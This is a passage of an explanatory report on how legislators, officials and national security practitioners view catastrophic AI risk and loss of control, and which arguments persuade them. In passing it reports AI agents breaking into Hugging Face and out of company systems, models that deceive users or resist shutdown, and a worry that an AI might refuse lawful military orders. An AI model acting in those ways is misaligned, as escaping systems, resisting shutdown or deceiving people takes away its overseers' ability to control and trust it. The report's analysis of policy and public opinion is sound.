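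The result also depends on how the analysis treats "I don't know" answers. The main analysis counts them as neutral. When Hatz and colleagues instead treated them as missing and estimated them from each person's other answers, officials in 2023 did expect significantly fewer benefits and more harm for the country as a whole. Officials probably became gloomier about AI in general without settling on a particular danger.

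Democrats and Republicans in local government mostly agreed about the risks they were asked about, but differed widely on what to do about them. Democrats were more likely to support most of the policies, from bias audits of hiring software to rules that AI systems must be safe, robust and fair. Still, 72 percent of all officials supported the safety rules, and 58 percent opposed a universal basic income.

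The survey also included a small framing experiment. Before the question about 2100, half the officials read a one-sentence reminder that some children born in their community today might still be alive that year. Advocates often appeal to future generations in this way, but the reminder had no statistically significant effect on the answers. This was a weak test because the reminder was so short and the question was about AI's effects in general. A longer appeal about extinction might work better.

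These results are more than three years old and come from people with little direct say over frontier AI. The typical municipality in the sample had about 5,000 residents. More than half of the officials did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 57 percent thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make any in the next few years. Hatz and colleagues argue that local officials matter because states sometimes copy them, as Washington State did with Seattle's guidelines on AI. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mainly supports work on existential risks, funded the survey.

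### State legislators

State legislators have done more than Congress to regulate AI, but they are hard to survey. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 of them in December 2021 and heard back from 129 offices in 44 states, or about 2 percent. The respondents resembled state legislators overall, except that slightly more were Republicans. But because so few replied, those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

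Jacobson and colleagues therefore also studied debates over AI laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Both kinds of evidence showed bipartisan support, even for regulation that might have been controversial. They attribute this to AI not yet being a partisan issue. Sponsors could present a bill as being about a subject on which the parties disagreed less, such as insurance pricing, and call on academics whom both sides trusted. Bipartisan support became harder to win once legislators connected AI with subjects on which the parties already had fixed positions, lobbyists became better organized, and proposals moved from studying AI to restricting it.

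This suggests that agreement on AI can come partly from vagueness. Two legislators who vote to set up a task force may disagree once it recommends a licensing office. The survey and the case studies end before catastrophic risk became a common political topic, so they can't show whether that framing has sped up or slowed the division.

The bills legislators introduce give a more recent indication of their priorities. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* counts more than 1,000 state bills on AI that year. The most common theme was how government uses and oversees AI, with 223 bills, followed by consumer protection. Introducing a bill takes little effort, and one law on frontier models can matter more than fifty bills on chatbots, but the count shows that most state legislative work on AI was about subjects other than frontier models.

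### National security practitioners

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed survey of American officials on catastrophic risk. They ran it for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of the 111 people who completed it, 87 percent had worked for the US government or still did, with a median of ten years' service. Respondents included retired generals, diplomats, intelligence officials and former National Security Council staff.

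Respondents gave a median probability of 33 percent that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and 87 percent of them put the probability at 10 percent or higher. Their estimates varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15 to 75 percent.

Some of that disagreement may be about words, since definitions of loss of control range from a brief escape to a permanent disaster. Two respondents who expected the same future could reasonably answer 75 percent and 5 percent if the first was thinking of a brief escape and the second of a permanent disaster. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which some people would already count as AI operating outside human control.

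The same respondents thought the worst outcomes were much less likely. Only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Most of them therefore seem to expect that people would survive a loss of control and probably recover from it.

### How much risk they would accept

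Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how high a risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group of respondents, 35 percent, wanted the risk to be below 1 percent. Another 12 percent would accept a risk of 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit.

The most quoted result compares each person's limit with the same person's estimate of the risk. Among those who answered both questions, 61 percent put the risk at or above their own limit. That was 34 people out of 56:

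| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | Share | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

Respondents chose ranges rather than exact figures, so the answers of the nine people in the middle row are ambiguous. Someone who chose "1 to under 5 percent" both times might think the risk is 2 percent and be willing to accept 4. Only the 25 people in the first row definitely thought the risk too high. They make up 45 percent of those who answered both questions and 23 percent of everyone in the survey. Another 55 people did not give definite answers to both questions, so it is unknown whether they thought the risk too high.

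Respondents also ranked the top threats from AI to American national security, and 72 percent put deliberate misuse by adversaries among their top three. This is consistent with the high level of concern about catastrophe and loss of control. An AI-designed virus would be misuse and could also kill more than 10 million people. Each person could name three threats, and 39 percent named the gradual handing over of human decisions to AI, which is a slow form of losing control. The emphasis on adversaries also fits the question, which was about threats to one country, and the respondents, who have spent their careers thinking about its enemies.

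Suppose an official puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3 percent, with 2 points from misuse and 1 from systems that escape control, but would accept a total of only 1 percent. That official would rank misuse first and also belong to the 61 percent. They could also put the chance of some loss of control in the next ten years at 33 percent, as long as they expected people to recover from nearly all such cases.

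Despite a high estimate of the risk, most respondents did not put safety ahead of speed. Asked to choose, 38 percent wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned toward safety and 29 percent toward speed. Although 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, only 44 percent thought international coordination would be effective against catastrophic risks, the lowest figure for any approach. About three quarters thought testing models would be effective.

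Respondents agreed much more about particular uses of AI. Ninety-six percent said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 56 percent would prohibit lethal weapons that act without human authorization. These limits are easier to agree on because nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe first.

### How far to trust the practitioners' survey

The Institute for Security and Technology sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a survey that took up to 50 minutes. People who already considered AI important were more likely to be in those networks and to accept, and 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The 33 percent median therefore describes a group of specialists and cannot be used to estimate what American national security officials think in general.

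Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have wanted to appear responsible. All participants saw the answer options in the same order, which can favor those near the top. Far fewer people answered the optional parts of the survey, and only 25 answered the part on chemical and biological weapons.

The Future of Life Institute supported the project as a partner. It campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, so it had an interest in alarming results. The think tank's policy is that supporters do not determine its conclusions, and several results don't help the case for prohibition, such as the low estimates for extinction and the doubts about international coordination. A funder can still influence which questions get asked. According to the foreword, the project aimed from the start to learn how officials weigh the risk of losing control against the benefits of advanced AI, and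 the 61 percent figure came from that comparison.

Speakers at the survey's launch event overstated some of its results. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), a summary of the event, quotes Mariami Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents are "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate of that probability was 33 percent, so the typical respondent thought it more likely not to happen. Another speaker said 70 percent of respondents believed that AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk of biological weapons. In the survey, 33 percent believed that, and a further 37 percent expected it within two or three years.

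### What members of Congress have said

None of these sources includes a similar survey of members of Congress, who are busy and have reasons to avoid committing to a position. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, instead studied their existing public statements. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most tasks.

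In a project that cost about $300, the author had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for every member's statements on AI. A second model, GPT-4o, then read the results and scored each member on three scales: how seriously they took AGI, how worried they were about risks to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China. On the last scale, 0 meant a member did not consider China relevant to AI, 50 meant China was one concern among several, and 100 meant it was the only concern. The author compared the scores with ratings of each member's political ideology.

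Roughly 20 members of Congress took AGI seriously, and Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 others. The post names 21 people, of whom ten are Democrats, ten are Republicans and one is the independent Senator Bernie Sanders. Belief in AGI was therefore not partisan, at least among the few who had expressed it.

Their fears did differ by party. The post describes 14 of the 21 as concerned about safety to some degree, with labels from "safety-pilled" to "maybe". These are Sanders, nine of the Democrats and four of the Republicans. The other seven were mainly worried about losing a race with China. They include Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat. A legislator who becomes convinced that AI will be extremely powerful may therefore vote either to slow it down or to build it faster.

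Three of the members of Congress most concerned about AI safety have technical training. Representative Bill Foster is a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer has studied for a master's degree in machine learning. This fits Field's finding that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety research, though three people is a small sample.

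### Noise in the coding

Language models can make up quotes or misjudge them. The author checked every quote in the post and many others and found few errors, but described the scores as noisy. Rescoring with different instructions might well produce a different list, particularly near the cutoff. One member, Jill Tokuda, is on the list because of very few statements. The author also noticed that members at both political extremes seemed more worried about humanity than moderates did, but warned that this pattern might not be real. A reader pointed out that Congress has few moderates, so one would expect few worried moderates on the graph.

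Humans can also find it hard to tell what a politician means. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, whom the post counts as concerned about safety, played a clip from the film *The Matrix* at a House hearing in June 2025. In the transcript from U.S. Congress (2025), he describes the clip as humanity's last survivors fighting a rogue AI army and calls it a wake-up call. He also says that China is "making an all-out push to dominate AGI". A coder could reasonably classify his remarks as fear of uncontrollable machines, fear of China, or both.

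The 151 members without substantial quotes are no easier to classify. Some may have no opinion, others may not have shared theirs, and the search may have missed what others said, so counting them as skeptics would be a mistake. The post is from January 2026, before AI agents broke out of company systems that summer, so some members have probably said more since.

### From statements to votes

A commenter on *What Washington Says About AGI* who works in politics warned that politicians' public statements can differ from their beliefs and should be compared with their votes. A politician can express concern about a problem and then oppose every bill that addresses it, since every bill has some flaw to cite. Such a politician may still be sincere. Marsh, the imaginary legislator, believed in the danger as much as anyone but voted against a licensing bill for fear of regulatory capture.

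Lieu, for example, has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally", and the post counts him as concerned about safety. But as co-chair of a House task force on AI, he told Politico that although people should perhaps be scared of frontier models, he would need to know "what is the threat or the harm" before writing legislation (quoted in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*).

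Some legislators' actions match their statements. Hawley and Blumenthal, both on the list as worried about safety, introduced the bill that would have the government evaluate loss of control. But Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so most members' voting records contain little to compare with their statements.

When House members talk about AI among themselves, they raise many other subjects. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from the office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a 2026 meeting of members. One was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another asked whether using someone's likeness in AI-generated pornography should be illegal. A third worried that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill. This is nearly the opposite of the practitioners' fear of weapons that act without permission, though both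 involve machines overriding people.

### Britain and the European Union

British evidence is thinner. In May 2023 YouGov surveyed 108 members of Parliament, a sample meant to represent the House of Commons, for Appraise, a network of AI policy professionals. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44 percent were optimistic about AI, while only 23 percent felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. An optimistic MP could still see a serious chance of catastrophe, as many optimistic AI researchers do. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* describes another YouGov poll of more than 100 MPs, in which 67 percent were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. The published summaries deal mainly with jobs, fairness, the pace of change and particular uses of AI.

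Catastrophic risk comes up in the UK Parliament. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned that autonomous AI systems might one day "evade human oversight and control", and the House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for a question about the warning. More than 100 UK lawmakers have backed ControlAI's campaign for a law on frontier AI, according to MLex's *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation*.

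The evidence on the European Union comes from debates and contracts instead of surveys. *Navigating the AI frontier* analyzes hearings that a European Parliament committee on AI held before the EU's AI Act. Members saw AI as both a risk and a source of innovation, and generally distrusted it. Some thought it was sentient, which supports the paper's conclusion that they needed to understand it better. By May 2026 the discussion was more specific. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* describes a committee debate on the cybersecurity risks of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, in which members asked the European Commission for urgent action.

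The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, had quietly hired outside specialists, including METR, to help regulators spot signs that a model might evade human oversight. According to the procurement records, a loss of control "may result in large-scale safety or security threats". Spending is better evidence of concern than a speech, but an agency may pay to watch for something it considers unlikely.

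### The answers by level of agreement

The table sorts the main results by the four questions. The groups and dates differ, so differences between rows may reflect who answered and when, as well as what they were asked. The row on congressional aides comes from a CNCT Capitol Pulse survey described in the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026).

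| Question | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risk real? | National security practitioners, 2026 | 87% saw at least a 10% chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years |
| Is the risk real? | National security practitioners, 2026 | 26% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050 |
| Is the risk real? | Members of Congress, statements to January 2026 | About 20 took AGI seriously, and 151 had no substantial quotes on AI |
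| Is the risk real? | Local officials, 2022–2023 | 56% expected AI to make great-power war more likely |
| Is the risk real? | UK MPs, 2023 | 44% were optimistic about AI in general |
| Is it urgent? | National security practitioners, 2026 | 80% expected human-level AI by 2035 |
| Is it urgent? | Local officials, 2022–2023 | 57% thought their government unlikely to face decisions on AI in the next few years |
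| Must government act? | Local officials, 2023 | 74% wanted government to regulate AI |
| Must government act? | 42 practitioners, mostly cybersecurity experts, 2026 | 93% wanted some regulatory standard for AI cyber risks |
| By which measure? | The same 42 practitioners | 36% preferred federal rules combined with rules for each sector, 31% sector rules alone, 26% mandatory federal rules |
| By which measure? | Congressional aides, 2026 | 57% preferred a combination of federal and state rules |
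| By which measure? | Local officials, 2022–2023 | 72% supported rules that AI must be safe, robust and fair, and 24% a universal basic income |

The evidence on urgency is the weakest. People who expect human-level AI by 2035 may not expect a disaster by then, and the local officials were thinking about their own local governments. There is also little evidence of what national legislators think about catastrophe, apart from what they have chosen to say in public.

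Support for some kind of action is high wherever people were asked about it, but it can divide quickly over what form the action should take. The same 42 practitioners answered both cybersecurity questions, and 93 percent of them wanted a standard, but only about a quarter thought mandatory federal rules for every sector were the most effective approach. A senator who heard only the first figure might draft such rules without knowing that most of these practitioners did not consider them the most effective option.

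## Which arguments persuade legislators and which put them off

Warnings about AI seem to persuade legislators most when they include a specific request and cite something that has already happened. Most of the evidence comes from campaigners' accounts of their own meetings and from legislators' letters. It shows which arguments some legislators accept, but not how they would have reacted to other arguments.

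### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has kept the most detailed record of such meetings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 first briefings she gave for the group between September 2024 and February 2026, usually with a colleague. She spoke to parliamentarians in 126 of them and only to their staff in the other 14. Most of the parliamentarians sat in the House of Commons or the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

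ControlAI asked parliamentarians to sign a statement that mentions extinction. When García Martínez first showed it to some staffers and MPs, they all told her nobody would sign a text with that word in it. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed it. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among them.

The first ten supporters were the hardest to win, because signing felt riskier when hardly anyone else had. Once there were 40 or 50, they began introducing their colleagues, and more constituents wrote to their MPs.

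In January 2026, members of the House of Lords raised superintelligence in two debates, one of them about an international moratorium. A forum user, lgonza, who co-wrote an evaluation of the campaign, reports that in March the Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with ControlAI's help, and that 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency, for example if they were reasonably likely to cause severe, large-scale harm to human life.

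Sobel went further in September with a bill to prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, but the government said the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

The gap between signatures and policy may exist partly because ControlAI mostly briefs backbenchers, who can start a debate but do not set government policy. lgonza found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one between a minister and ControlAI.

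### What the signers agreed to

ControlAI's statement first reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then praises specialized AI for helping science and public services, and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

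A parliamentarian who thinks extinction very unlikely could sign the first sentence because it accurately reports what the experts said. The claim that signers make themselves is about security. The request is also easy to accept because it asks the government to keep an existing promise, without specifying what the regulation should contain.

The signers agree on two of the four questions, that superintelligence would be dangerous and that government must act. They do not take a position on how urgent the matter is or which measure to adopt. Marsh, the imaginary legislator who opposed licensing and preferred liability, could have signed without changing position.

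lgonza considers the request a fairly demanding one, because it asks politicians to take a public position on a technical and controversial subject. That is a good description of what the first ten signers did, but the hundredth signer took much less of a risk. The September letter was more demanding for everyone, since it supported a specific prohibition that the government opposed. At least one person, the Labour MP John McDonnell, signed both, so for some supporters the first signature was a step toward a stronger commitment.

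### The 48.5 percent conversion rate

According to lgonza, about 48.5 percent of the politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support its cause later signed. The figure excludes anyone who signed without a meeting or before one. García Martínez (2025) earlier reported a rate of one in three in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

These rates describe people who agreed to a meeting. If a campaign writes to 1,000 politicians, 150 accept a briefing and 75 of those sign, then half of the people it met have signed, but only 7.5 percent of those it approached. Politicians who make time for a 45-minute briefing on AI are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the email. By lgonza's count, ControlAI's supporters in May 2026 made up about 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians. The staffers who predicted that nobody would sign were wrong, but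 many of the politicians they work with may have been unwilling to.

There is also no comparison group, so the rate does not measure how much the briefing contributed. ControlAI's totals suggest that many people signed for other reasons. If each of its roughly 160 meetings had been with a new politician, a rate of 48.5 percent would have produced about 78 signatures. The campaign had 125 by May 5, 2026, so about 47 people would have signed without a briefing. lgonza credits constituents' emails with only five to ten signatures, so colleagues may have persuaded many of the others.

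The rise from one in three to nearly one in two has several possible explanations. García Martínez may have improved her pitch, the list of supporters may have become more reassuring, or news about AI may have made the warning more believable.

The evaluation relies on ControlAI's impact report, its website and conversations with its staff. lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on a draft. The evaluation discloses all this and recommends giving ControlAI more money. The list of supporters is public, but only the campaign knows how many people refused.

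lgonza also compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that it recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, slightly more than the 87 whom the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, recruited in 2011. But the People's Pledge figure counts only MPs. ControlAI's 125 supporters include 32 members of the devolved legislatures, and the other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. That makes about 35 MPs a year, well under half the rate of the People's Pledge. ControlAI still did well for a team of about three people with no contacts in Parliament and a subject that few politicians knew.

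### Congressional staff, 2023 to 2026

Akash Wasil, then at the Center for AI Safety, had an earlier and more mixed experience in Washington. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, covers the 50 to 70 meetings that Wasil held with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Most staffers had no firm opinion on extinction and wanted to learn, though Wasil had expected them to dismiss it as science fiction. They asked what a large language model was and how many companies built frontier AI. They also asked about deepfakes, and about how to regulate without hurting innovation or losing to China.

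Staffers' concern about extinction seldom led to action. Many were glad that someone was thinking about it but did not plan to work on it themselves or expect their member of Congress to. About a tenth of the offices were considering legislation. Wasil counted roughly four staffers, one Republican and three Democrats, who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with a bill.

Wasil usually mentioned loss of control as one of several dangers, and later regretted not emphasizing it more. His meetings are therefore weak evidence of how congressional staff react to warnings about superintelligence.

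Staffers are also polite to visitors. Wasil and García Martínez both tried to allow for this by looking at what people did afterward, such as offering introductions. Wasil's meetings led to introductions to two members of Congress.

ControlAI has worked in Washington since mid-2025 and reports more than 100 briefings of "members of Congress and staff". lgonza breaks this down as 18 members, plus staff at more than 90 offices. The group has also helped constituents send over 195,000 messages to their representatives. These numbers measure effort, not how many offices changed their position. The results in Canada are more tangible, since Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, credits the group's work with leading to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence.

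Some members of Congress raise catastrophic risk themselves. The Office of Rep. Dave Min describes an April 2026 House subcommittee roundtable with executives and academics, where many members worried about Anthropic's Mythos model and its ability to break into secure systems. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he did not think AI was going to kill us. But he said the government should seriously fund AI safety research, which Crane could also support even if they disagree about extinction.

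### The letter from 35 members of Congress

In May 2026, 35 members of the House from both parties wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, about what AI could do to software security. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, led the effort. (Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which reported the letter first, counted 32 signers.)

The text published by the Office of Rep. Bob Latta (2026) begins with Mythos. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, and that more than 99 percent of all the flaws it found were unrepaired at the time of the announcement. The members argued that AI could now find flaws faster than people could fix them, so the government needed a plan for handling the large number of reports.

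They made seven requests, including early access to powerful models for trusted defenders, help for operators of critical infrastructure, and a process for noticing sudden jumps in what AI can do. They asked for a staff briefing within 30 days and a written answer within 45.

The letter does not mention extinction or loss of control, although Bill Foster, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, three of the members most concerned about AI safety, signed it. But the process for noticing sudden jumps would cover models' ability to do AI research, which matters to people who fear superintelligence, as well as their ability to help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Members who cared only about hospital computers could sign the letter for a different reason.

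Letters like this are good evidence of which arguments legislators are willing to use in public, but weaker evidence of what persuaded the signers, because members who want many signatures will choose reasons their colleagues can accept.

### Arguments that seem to help

The best-supported advice is to bring a concrete request. Two campaigners who worked in different countries and spoke mainly to different kinds of people both ran into difficulty without one. A parliamentarian once interrupted García Martínez to ask, "what can I do about it?", and added that people could be aware of the problem and still not know what to do next. She now brings up possible steps earlier in the conversation. In Washington, many staffers asked Wasil for draft legislation, which Wasil did not have.

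A detailed request also gives people more to disagree with, so García Martínez advises campaigners to decide in advance what they would concede. For example, someone who wants mandatory safety tests might insist that the tests be independent but accept either a new or an existing agency to run them.

Legislators also respond to real incidents. In November 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the Director of National Intelligence about AI-enabled cyberattacks. Their letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), opens with four recent developments. For instance, AI had uncovered serious flaws in PHP, which millions of websites use, and banks had found AI agents in customers' accounts without always knowing who had sent them. The senators then asked a federal task force to bring developers, security companies and agencies together to strengthen defenses.

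Two days later, 26 members of the House, seven of them Republicans, announced a caucus on AI safety. Its founders cited the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and warned of "loss of control over advanced systems" (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The three co-chairs, George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer, had all signed the May letter, which did not mention loss of control. The attack may have made them more willing to name that danger, or the wording may differ because the letter was about software flaws and the caucus is about AI safety.

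Incidents can be ambiguous. One of the senators' four examples was a Chinese-developed model that tried to connect to a server in China during a security test, which they acknowledged did not show deliberate malicious behavior. Legislators also tend to ask for remedies that fit the incident. Faster software repairs are a sensible response to Mythos, but they would not satisfy someone who wants to prevent superintelligence.

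Framing the subject as a matter of national security helps make it respectable across parties. The day the House letter went out, Republican Senator Jim Banks wrote to senior officials about the security risks of advanced AI and competition with China. He praised the Trump administration's handling of these threats, so a Republican can evidently ask for oversight without attacking the president (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*). In Britain, the Labour peer Luciana Berger is leading a campaign with ControlAI to have AI formally recognized as a national and global security threat (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*).

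But the security argument, like talk of a race, can lead officials to speed up. At the April roundtable, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned members that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on national security concerns.

The evidence that naming authorities helps persuade legislators comes mostly from García Martínez's own observations. If she says "AI poses an extinction risk", she expects to be asked "How so?" and to have to answer without being a scientist. If she instead hands over the 2023 statement on extinction, the parliamentarian reads the list of signers. One remarked, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." This gets her a hearing, but another parliamentarian who has met Yann LeCun can name an authority on the other side.

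Basic facts about AI can also change a conversation with a legislator. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians she had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI. They were very surprised to learn that when a model deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to. She explains this with the phrase "AI is grown, not built". The phrase simplifies, since developers choose the data and training methods, but parliamentarians can remember it and repeat it when constituents ask why they signed. Nobody has counted how many parliamentarians signed because of this explanation.

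### Arguments and messengers that put legislators off

There is less evidence about which arguments put legislators off, because a legislator who loses interest rarely explains why. García Martínez's experience with presenting the claim about extinction on its own suggests that a probability on its own would be no more persuasive. A legislator who hears "10 percent" can ask where the number comes from, and published estimates differ widely.

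A forecast with a date is also risky because the date may pass while the legislator is still in office. An anonymous lawmaker's remark on extreme predictions is one of the few direct signs of how members of Congress react to them. In their May letter, the House members avoided the problem of dates by saying that agencies must be ready "regardless of how quickly one expects AI capabilities to advance". Both people who expect superintelligence in two years and people who never expect it could sign that statement.

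Some parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. She replies that Hinton and Bengio give the same warning, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak publicly. ControlAI may benefit from the same suspicion of companies. Several parliamentarians said technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to hear from someone else. ControlAI does not sell AI, though it has backers of its own, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

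Other objections had little to do with the messenger:

- A staffer said that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" This person doubted that the risk was real, and a demonstration of what newer models can do might have helped.
- A parliamentarian thought that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks. García Martínez would ask whether boards always prevent harm. The real disagreement was about whether government must act.
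- Others pointed out that governments had failed even to remove videos of suicides from the internet, so they could hardly manage something as powerful as AI. She answers that this is a reason to act before a technology is released. A specific and enforceable proposal would probably do more to persuade someone who doubts that regulation works.

### How wording changes voters' answers

Campaigners bring polls to meetings with legislators to show that voters care. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey that asked 1,007 likely American voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. The table shows four of the eight questions, and another that asked voters to choose between a ban and no regulation.

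| Question | First option, or support | Second option, or opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation? | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release? | 71% | 13% |
| Required or voluntary government review? | 65% | 22% |
| Federal national-security testing? | 59% | 23% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation? | 63% | 17% |

The 19-point range reflects more than wording, because the questions describe different policies and only some offer an alternative. In a cleaner test, the institute twice described a ban on local data centers in identical words but offered different alternatives. Fifty-seven percent chose the ban over data centers with no AI rules, but only 38 percent chose it over data centers with safeguards.

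The difference was even larger for a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's. Support was 63 percent when the alternative was no regulation and 21 percent when it was mandatory standards. Supporters and opponents of a ban could each quote one of these figures accurately, so a senator who hears either should ask what the alternative was.

Question format also matters. In a separate question, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, yet only 21 percent chose a similar-sounding ban over standards. Respondents may have distinguished smarter-than-human AI from anything more powerful than today's models. People also tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when the question includes no drawbacks or alternatives.

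The AI Policy Institute describes its work as independent research meant to inform policymakers, the media and the public. The campaigner García Martínez sometimes cites its polls in her briefings to argue for regulation. The answer options may have favored her side, because the "standards" option promised protection against bioweapons and against AI that evades human control, while the "no regulation" option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Respondents came from opt-in online panels. The institute did publish the full wording of every question, so readers can judge it themselves.

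Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to most questions, but Republicans were more supportive of security-related measures. Sixty-five percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats supported national-security testing, while Democrats were somewhat more supportive of government-led standards and coordination with allies. García Martínez advises campaigners against preparing a different speech for each party, because colleagues talk to each other and will notice. She found that a parliamentarian's background, such as training in computer science, affected a meeting more than party did.

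### Whether to lead with extinction

Campaigners disagree about whether to open with extinction or with dangers that seem closer and less strange. Supporters of opening with extinction can point to the signatures ControlAI collected, which the staffers had thought impossible to get. They also argue that the opening affects what legislators will do later. A campaigner who starts with electricity bills might win a moratorium on data centers and be no closer to an international ban on superintelligence. ControlAI refuses to support measures that do not address extinction, including such moratoriums.

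Wasil adds that people in Washington's AI safety community often discouraged one another from speaking directly, and thinks this slowed new policy work. Wasil also accepts that some of them would lose influence if they said everything they believed.

The best evidence on the other side concerns the public. In a randomized trial in March 2026, the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. Extinction came last, with a score of 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100. A campaign that needs thousands of people to write letters should probably not open with extinction. But Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found little sign that mentioning extinction makes people forget about present harms.

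The trial does not contradict ControlAI's results. A parliamentarian in a 45-minute briefing can ask questions, look through a list of scientists and sign a text that reports what those scientists said. Members of the public who read a warning about extinction on their own have less help deciding whether to believe it, and may not see what they could do about the risk.

ControlAI's success is also limited evidence that the word "extinction" persuades parliamentarians. The statement opens with Nobel Prize winners, then mentions the benefits of AI, national security and an existing government promise. Any of these could have persuaded parliamentarians to sign, and the word "extinction" could even have put some off. ControlAI could test the word's effect by randomly showing each parliamentarian either the current statement or a version that says "catastrophe" instead.

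Such an experiment would need many meetings. If ControlAI had split its 140 briefings evenly between the two versions, and just under half of those briefed had signed, a difference of less than about 16 percentage points could easily have been due to chance. The group would have to combine results from several countries to detect a smaller effect.

Even with a clear result, the best word would depend on the policy a campaigner wants. If ten more parliamentarians signed a sentence about "catastrophe" than one about "extinction", a campaigner for mandatory testing should switch to "catastrophe", because those ten could vote for testing whatever they think about extinction. A campaigner for a ban on superintelligence would have less to gain, since a parliamentarian who won't sign a sentence about extinction is unlikely to vote for a ban meant to prevent it.

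## The September 2026 warnings and why Congress did not act

In September 2026, Anthropic employees said publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and by the end of that week the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI wanted development to slow down. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, but by early December, after the November elections, Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI. This suggests that the lack of a clear warning from people who build the technology was not the only thing holding legislators back.

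### Coxon's resignation

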